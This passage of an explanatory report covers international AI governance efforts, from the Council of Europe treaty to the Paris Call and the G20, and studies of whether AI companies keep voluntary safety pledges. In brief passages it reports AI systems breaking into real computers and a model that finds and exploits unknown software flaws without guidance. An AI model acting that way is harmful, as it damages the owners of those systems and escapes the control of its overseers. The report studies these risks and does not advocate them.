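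These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires a state only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The state must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's obligations to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration later.

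In a country that chose the first option, a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan would need to meet the treaty's standards on discrimination, transparency and remedies. Another country could declare that its existing consumer law and some official guidance were appropriate measures, and the same bank might have to change nothing. If a government used AI to decide who gets a benefit, the full duties would apply in both countries.

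The United States, which took part as an observer, pressed hardest for this flexibility. According to press reports from the talks, it wanted the treaty to cover companies only where a state opted in, and Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan supported it. The European Commission wanted companies covered from the start. More than a hundred civil society groups and academics urged the negotiators not to exempt the private sector. Campaigners had fewer chances to make that case in person because the negotiators had moved the drafting into a group open only to states, reportedly also at the United States' request.

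There is no good public evidence that AI companies jointly asked for the exemption. They had an obvious interest in it, and the American government may have been protecting them without being asked. Its motive could also have been constitutional, since the United States is wary of treaties that prescribe how it regulates private conduct. The treaty kept its wording on companies but lost most of the obligation, much as New York's final law lost the duty that could have stopped a release.

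The convention enters into force about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No one ratified it in its first year, and it was still not in force at the start of 2026. American ratification would normally take 67 votes in the Senate. The convention will have no court of its own and no fines. The parties will report on what they have done and discuss it at a conference, and anyone harmed by an AI system will have to rely on national courts.

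Governments have also stopped treating the convention as the obvious foundation for rules on frontier AI. The declaration that leaders and companies signed in Paris in November 2026 lists the earlier efforts it builds on, including the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments. The list omits the convention, although Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway had signed both.

### A scientific panel without recommendations

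The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum but has so far been the least involved in companies' safety commitments. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's membership. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, all 193 member states met with companies, academics and campaigners.

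According to the panel's first report, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. No treaty on frontier development would achieve much without both countries. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This keeps the panel acceptable to governments that disagree, but it means others have to draft the rules.

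The UN dialogue may not be the place where governments agree limits on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that it drew more than 1,500 written submissions in advance, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is a sensible priority for a country with few data centres and no frontier developer, but it means that a negotiation among all 193 states would probably start with access to AI rather than limits on it. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

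Executives take part in the UN system through a commission that the International Telecommunication Union launched in July. Its members include heads of state and senior people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission chose to prioritize the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthy subject that poses no risk to developers of having a model blocked.

### China's companies and China's organisation

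In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed AI safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about their systems. The signatories overlap very little with the American-led groups, although Zhipu had also signed at Seoul. The written promises are similar to the Western ones, but they cover less about the thresholds for catastrophic risk that the Seoul text required.

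An industry alliance published the commitments, but its main coordinator is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. In July 2026 the Academy launched an initiative at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum has to persuade NIST to take up its members' practices, whereas in China the same institute can organise the companies' pledge, advise the ministry and present the methods to other countries.

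China's larger proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang suggested in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with Shanghai as its provisional seat. The agreement is more formal than anything the Western summits have produced, since such agreements normally commit members to fund and run the organisation. But Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which doesn't sound like a regulator, and it would not subject frontier developers to inspection.

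The United States has been gathering its own partners. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, the American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica that month, and in September they also signed a call for international controls that the United States did not support. Countries can easily sign such texts while none of them is binding, and a country can reasonably want both American chips and some say over American models.

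### The calls of autumn 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They wanted the agreement to build on and enforce companies' voluntary commitments, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). As of December 2026, no such agreement exists, though governments have come closer to addressing the subject.

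*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September 2026 with signatures from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 by the end of the week. The United States and China did not sign. Britain, where Google DeepMind is headquartered, and France, where Mistral is based, were also missing from the first list.

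The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and call states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. The wording on testing is odd because the leaders asked companies for mandatory tests, which only a legislature can impose.

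This institution looks much like the one OpenAI's leaders proposed in May 2023. The UN secretary-general endorsed a similar idea within weeks of their post, so it had been in circulation for more than three years. The signatories gave two reasons for acting now: AI systems had recently broken into real computers, and leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development. Amodei's essay had come out nine days earlier. Industry's warnings evidently helped bring the subject to heads of government, but the incidents could have done so on their own. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) pointed out that the American government was at the same time rejecting any push to regulate AI.

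Companies and governments signed a joint text on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and remained open to more signatories. Google and Meta are on neither list. The texts also differ slightly, as only the Dutch version includes verification among the urgent priorities.

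Developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which the Seoul commitments had not required. Most of the other promises contain loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits evaluators on its own terms can keep doing so. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In the EU, companies already have this duty. Where no authority has recognised a standard for frontier models, this adds nothing until one does, though a government could then cite the promise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported CeSIA's complaint that the document lacked teeth.

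### Britain's compact and the G20

On 22 September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes both the United States and China (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also insisted that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

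On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and proposed four guardrails for it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

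Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and his announcement came out on the same day as Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals. The conversations may have sharpened his sense of urgency, but they can't have given him the idea, which he had put forward ten weeks before. The guardrails are also too general to trace to any company's text. On 1 December Hassabis supported the prime minister in a post on X, calling the regulation and governance of AI very important, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). The endorsement places no burden on Google yet. Google's response to a draft that imposes a duty would be a better test of its support, particularly as the company had not appeared among the signatories in Paris three weeks earlier.

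The G20 has not adopted any part of the proposal, and its recent record is discouraging. Under the American presidency, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill on 2 September called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. They preferred existing rules for each sector to new regulation, and affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best met their needs. Their statement shows what the members could agree on, though it came out before Burnham's first pitch and so isn't a reply to him. A year earlier, under South Africa, the G20's *Chair’s Statement* (2025) acknowledged the need for global cooperation but also affirmed the entitlements of each jurisdiction.

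The G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could keep the compact out of a final text. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. Britain could go ahead with a smaller group, as France did in November, but the compact would lose the one advantage the G20 has over the Paris Call.

### Domestic law before treaties

Governments have often initiated this coordination. Britain asked developers for safety policies before the Bletchley summit, the OECD wrote the questionnaire that companies now fill in, and France convened the leaders and executives who signed the Paris Call. Companies supplied much of the content, as with the Hiroshima code, and ministers at the Seoul summit were able to build on the companies' frameworks. These efforts have not yet produced a rule between states that a developer could be punished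 for breaking.

Industry coordination had the least influence on the one binding treaty. The Council of Europe began preparatory work on it in 2019, four years before the Frontier Model Forum was founded, and drew more on human rights law than on company practice. How the treaty treated companies depended on the domestic law each side had or expected. The EU was finishing the AI Act during the talks and could meet the treaty's duties through that law, so covering companies would require little more of the EU. The United States had no comparable federal law and would have needed one to cover them.

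If that pattern holds, industry coordination will influence treaties mainly through the national laws it helps to shape, and a US federal law will lead to a common rule sooner than another summit declaration would. Britain is trying the opposite order. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. The argument for waiting is that a British law could conflict with whatever the G20 agrees. But waiting means that British negotiators must ask other countries to accept duties that no British statute yet imposes, and that the timing of a domestic law depends on governments that may never sign an agreement.

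## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Britain is putting off its AI law, so for now developers' own voluntary commitments are the main limit on what they do there. If companies reliably kept such commitments, a binding law would add little. Several groups have tried to measure whether companies keep them, starting with the commitments American companies made to the White House in 2023.

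### The eight White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

The commitments covered less than the publicity suggested. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. A company that released nothing stronger had little to do under several of the commitments.

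Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage in the text and worth one point or none. For the commitment on protecting model weights, for example, they asked whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside tests.

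| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias, privacy and harm to children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangers | 53% |
| Red teaming | Have insiders and outsiders attack the models | 35% |
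| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |
| Reports from outsiders | Reward people who find flaws | 34% |
| Security of weights | Protect unreleased models from theft | 23% |

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%.

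The high score for watermarking is partly due to companies that make no audio or images, which received those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them still averaged 84%, but six of the eight sat on the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind the main provenance standard, so they had promised to support something they were already helping to write.

The study gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. They differ only because Palantir is scored zero in the lower average and full marks in the higher one. At least ten companies scored zero in both.

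The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum may also explain the gap, since its six members all signed in July and took the top six places. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. This suggests that signing early mattered less than being a large developer with staff to write such documents, though Inflection is a poor test because most of its team left for Microsoft in 2024.

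### Silence or breach

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not always mean the company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how, since describing the defences could help a thief.

That excuse is weaker for other commitments. A company that rewards outsiders for finding flaws has to advertise the reward, or nobody will look for flaws, yet half the companies scored zero on this commitment. Where a company had promised to publish information, not publishing it is a breach, at least for models the promise covers. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations.

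High scores can mislead too. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The study also had no baseline, so it can't show which promises changed a company's behaviour.

Outsiders learn of some breaches only if the company discloses them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its policy's update log that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

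### How much the safety frameworks promise

At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. In September 2024, only four had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later found frameworks from ten of the 16, but xAI had only a draft in time for Paris. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had still published nothing. About nine of the 16, or 56%, therefore met the deadline with a finished text, though the true share may be slightly higher because the study doesn't classify IBM or Samsung.

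The Seoul promise probably had some effect. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks that year. Without a deadline, some of those companies might have waited longer. But publishing a framework takes little effort, and its value depends on what it commits the company to do.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, rated 12 frameworks, including those of companies that joined the Seoul commitments later. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance within the company. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important. They scored firm commitments such as "we will"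 higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

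These scores rate the promises, not whether companies kept them. Still, the vagueness that lowers a score also makes a broken promise harder to detect. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept.

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades also reflect matters such as military use and performance on safety benchmarks, so they do not measure how well companies kept their promises. More relevantly, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The panel was not neutral about regulation, since it included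 the founder of Encode, which sponsored California's SB 53, but anyone can check this finding against the companies' published texts.

### Companies that rewrote their own rules

xAI's case comes closest to a plain breach. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model's cyber abilities also exceeded thresholds in xAI's February draft. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. It also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give them information. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

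They found none for some of Google DeepMind's changes in 2025 either. An earlier version of the company's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates". It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a release would add beyond what competitors' models already posed. The revision wasn't a retreat on every point, since it also extended the framework to manipulation and misalignment.

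OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025. It said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks had really changed and saying so publicly. Such a release would make one company's restraint less useful.

Anthropic made the largest change and gave the longest explanation. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. That version, from May 2025, had already excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the next level of security had to stop, and Anthropic first put that level into effect the same month. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the weights.

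In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the federal government had not acted, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Those safeguards included security against the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND considered "currently not possible". An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

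The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains conditional promises instead. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match them or delay. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which careless developers overtake a responsible one that pauses, "has not yet arisen".

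Critics felt misled, and one recalled in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also regretted the change but thought that breaking a commitment openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. Openness lets outsiders object, but it gives them no power to hold the company to the old text. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability under which someone must be able to observe the conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. Anthropic's explanation largely met the first condition and partly met the second, but not the third.

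### Restraint that cost something

Other cases suggest that companies don't abandon every promise that becomes expensive. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Anthropic, one of these developers, says its framework led it to develop better filters. It also says the costs were reasonable, so this is evidence that a company can keep a promise when the expense is moderate.

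OpenAI postponed an open model in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it in early August. The delay was short, but it came before the weights were public, when more testing could still help.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. It released a version with safeguards to the public in June. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, but it also gained a reputation for caution and for unusually powerful models. Marketing is a less plausible explanation for its earlier refusal to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use, which lost it a contract.

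In the most recent case, which is still unresolved, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause on 30 November. It came nine months after the company withdrew its promise to pause, which shows that a company may do more than its written framework promises, as well as less. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and after only a few days it is too early to judge what Anthropic will lose by this one.

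Anthropic now also publishes goals that it says are not hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

### Two labs and a costly test

A company that sincerely wants to keep a safety test might still drop it because of competition. Suppose two labs each expect to earn $10 billion from their next model. A thorough test costs a lab $2 billion, mostly through delay. A lab that relaxes the test while its rival keeps it takes $4 billion of sales from the rival. Each relaxed test also costs each lab an expected $3 billion, because an accident at one would frighten away the other's customers too.

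| Profit in billions of dollars | B keeps the test | B relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the test | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 1, B: 11 |
| A relaxes it | A: 11, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 4 |

If B keeps the test, A earns 11 by relaxing it and 8 by keeping it. If B relaxes the test, A earns 4 by relaxing it too and 1 by keeping it. Whatever B does, A earns more by relaxing the test, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 4, although both would have earned 8 if they had kept the test. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, which could be far larger.

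Now suppose a regulator catches half of the labs that relax the test and fines them $12 billion. The expected fine is $6 billion.

| Profit after expected fines | B keeps the test | B relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the test | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 1, B: 5 |
| A relaxes it | A: 5, B: 1 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Each lab now does better by keeping the test, whatever the other does. In this example, relaxing always gains a lab $3 billion, so any expected fine above that amount is enough to deter it. With these figures, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small, unless damage to the company's reputation made up the difference. The rule must also bind both labs. If it bound only A, B would relax and A would be left with a payoff of 1.

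Labs could sometimes keep their commitments without a regulator. Suppose two labs release one model after another, and each keeps the test until it sees the other relax it, then relaxes it for good. A lab earns 8 every round while both keep the test, but relaxing it first earns 11 once and 4 in every later round. Keeping the test is worthwhile if a lab values profit in the next round at least three-sevenths (about 43%) as much as profit now. Anthropic's conditional promises follow a similar logic. But a lab can only respond to what it sees, and the compliance studies suggest that labs reveal too little for this strategy to work well. More competitors would make cooperation harder still.

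The result also depends on how much of the damage falls on the lab that causes it. If a lab expected to lose more than $6 billion from relaxing its test, it would keep the test even without a rule or a promise from its rival. Strict liability for accidents could raise the expected loss to that level if the lab could afford to pay.

### What weak compliance says about law

An average compliance score is a poor guide to whether companies would keep their most important promises. Reporting a model's abilities and joining a watermarking group are easy and common. Promises to stop developing a valuable model are rarely tested, and four leading companies loosened theirs before anyone could observe whether they would keep them. A law would add the most by covering these promises and duties such as securing model weights, where an inspector could check compliance that the public can't see.

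There is some evidence that upcoming legal duties influence what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though these often still lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. A legal duty can also lead a company to separate what it must do from what it says it hopes to do. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with regulations in December 2025, so when it rewrote its voluntary policy two months later, the text that California can enforce did not necessarily change.

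A failure to keep voluntary commitments does not necessarily lead to a law. California's legislators cited inconsistent reporting by developers when they made reporting compulsory. In Washington, companies made the 2023 commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress has passed no law covering the same duties for frontier developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Legislators can also draw opposite conclusions from the same failure. If Anthropic can't protect its models from the most capable nation-states without government help, one senator might want to require that protection and pay for part of it, while another might oppose requiring something no company can yet do.

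## When a pledge takes the place of a law

A voluntary pledge can prevent a law by satisfying the people who would otherwise have campaigned for it. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explain how this happens. They wrote about pollution, but their reasoning applies to any industry that expects regulation.

### Why campaigners may stop pressing

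In the theory, companies first decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily. The people harmed by the pollution see this and decide whether to organise a campaign, which takes staff, lawyers and months of members' time. If they organise, the strictness of the law depends on how hard they and the companies each lobby. If they don't, they get only the voluntary cuts.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to campaigners and organising for it costs them 40. Without a pledge, campaigning leaves them 60 better off, so they do it. If the companies offer a pledge worth 65, the law would add only 35 to that, which is less than the cost of organising, so the campaigners don't campaign. Any pledge worth more than 60 has this effect, so the companies have little reason to offer much more. Monopolists usually deter rivals by making entry less attractive, but in this theory companies deter campaigners by making it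 more attractive to stay out of politics.

The pledge must also leave the companies better off than the law would. If the law would cost them 90 and fighting it another 10, a pledge that costs them 50 would halve their total cost.

The companies must also trust one another. If five equal companies share the pledge, each contributes 13 of the 65. If one drops out, the pledge falls to 52, the law is then worth another 48, and the campaign starts. The company saves 10 by leaving but then faces a cost of 20, so it does better by staying in. With twenty companies, one departure reduces the pledge only to about 62, which is still enough to prevent a campaign. Each company is then tempted to leave the work to the others. A small group of developers can therefore sustain this kind of pledge more easily than a large one can.

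Campaigns can also fail. If a failed campaign leaves the pledge in place, campaigners should multiply the benefit the law would add to the pledge by their chance of winning the law, and compare the result with the cost of organising. The table shows the smallest pledge that would stop them from campaigning. The last column assumes a lower cost, because volunteers and donations can be easier to find after a frightening accident.

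| Chance of winning the law | Pledge needed if organising costs 40 | Pledge needed if organising costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 85 |
| 70% | 43 | 79 |
| 40% | 0 | 63 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

An accident should therefore push companies to offer more, unless the law has so little chance of passing that they don't need to offer anything. Companies may offer little because they feel little threat of a law, so a weak pledge is poor evidence that the pledge displaced one.

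Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on American data about releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more where membership was higher. This supports the claim that companies respond to the threat, although places with many conservationists may also have more customers and employees who dislike pollution. The study doesn't show that the cuts then stopped any law.

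### Who gains from the bargain

Both sides gain in the example because the campaigners get 65 instead of 60 and the companies pay 50 instead of 100. Maxwell and colleagues derived conditions under which self-regulation, if it occurs, leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are counted.

The result holds only under certain conditions, because a pledge can change which law campaigners can win. Suppose the companies use their pledge to persuade legislators that a weaker law, worth 80, is enough. Campaigning would now leave the campaigners only 40 better off, so they will accept a pledge worth 45 and stop. They end up 15 worse off than if the companies had promised nothing and the campaigners had fought for the original law.

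The example also assumes that companies keep their word. If they deliver only half the pledge, it is worth 32.5. Campaigners who foresee this will press for the law, but those who trust the companies will not, and will lose nearly half of the 60 they could have had. They can organise once they find out, but public alarm may have faded by then. If that raises the cost of organising to 70, it is no longer worth doing. This is a serious problem for AI because Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised the White House in 2023.

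Most people who benefit from a law never campaign for it, so they save no organising costs when a pledge replaces it. Suppose the law would be worth another 200 to these people, and the pledge 130. They lose 70 by the bargain, while the campaigners gain 5 and the companies 50, so the total falls by 15. With frontier AI, the people left out of the bargain would include almost everyone outside the country where campaigners and companies make it.

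### Experiments with voters, activists and officials

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested the theory's central claim directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation. They described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to participants and measured the effect on each group's demand for government regulation.

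Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The voters' reaction is not very surprising, since most of them have little time for environmental policy. The result for activists and officials is more troubling, because one would expect them to notice that a programme is modest.

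Another set of experiments suggests a remedy. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a policy of enrolling households in green energy by default. When the researchers explained how little the default would achieve, the loss of support disappeared. People seem to have supported the tax less because they hoped the default would be a painless solution.

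These results apply only partly to AI. An official can compare a voluntary 10% cut in emissions with a compulsory 30% cut, but a promise of "robust internal controls" has no such figure, so critics have to argue from its wording to show that it is modest. That probably makes it easier for a pledge to displace a law. But the effect depends on participation, and developers in China and elsewhere stayed out of the main American pledge. The experiments also measured what people wanted after reading about a programme, not how a senator votes after months of lobbying and news coverage.

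### The regulator that Washington considered

The United States has come close to a real test. President Trump began his second term by repealing many of President Biden's AI rules. On 2 June 2026 he signed the executive order that lets developers give the government early access to their models. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

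Six weeks later, on 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more ambitious plan: an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator. Companies would at first voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, review would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

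Hassabis proposed a voluntary stage to prepare for a compulsory one. If Washington had followed his proposal, coordination would have come before law and shaped it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* welcomed the model in principle but listed questions that neither Hassabis nor the administration had answered, including who would pay for the body and whether it would have guaranteed access to models. Its three experts wanted no industry money to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". They compared companies that pay their own evaluators with the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

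The plan then stalled, according to 李's summary of a report by The Information based on unnamed sources. Officials had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. The three companies, which had wanted a federal role, went on to plan SAFA without one.

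If this account is right, two chief executives stopped the order through ordinary opposition and the companies' joint effort came afterwards, so the voluntary scheme was not what stopped it. However, the White House's instruction made public regulation conditional on agreement among competitors. A company that dislikes regulation can then delay it by refusing to agree, although here the White House seems to have asked only the three companies that were already willing.

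### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Huang for Nvidia and Zuckerberg for Meta. News reports do not name Amazon or Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, among the signatories. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies' leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

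The text runs to one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
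- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has any problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same question.
- An independent committee of the company's board that oversees these teams and receives their reports.

An auditor working from this text would check whether a company's controls operate "as intended", but the company itself defines what is intended. Suppose a developer intends its monitoring to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks. If the monitoring catches 55%, the auditor can report success. The signatories set no threshold at which a company must hold back a model, and the text has no penalty for ignoring the auditor.

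Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcement. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act against a company that misled its customers about the four layers.

Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump also spoke of naming someone to oversee the agreement, and of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". By 4 October Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton knows how a government agency can control a private regulator because he previously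 chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, but as director of national intelligence he has no power to fine a developer for breaking a promise.

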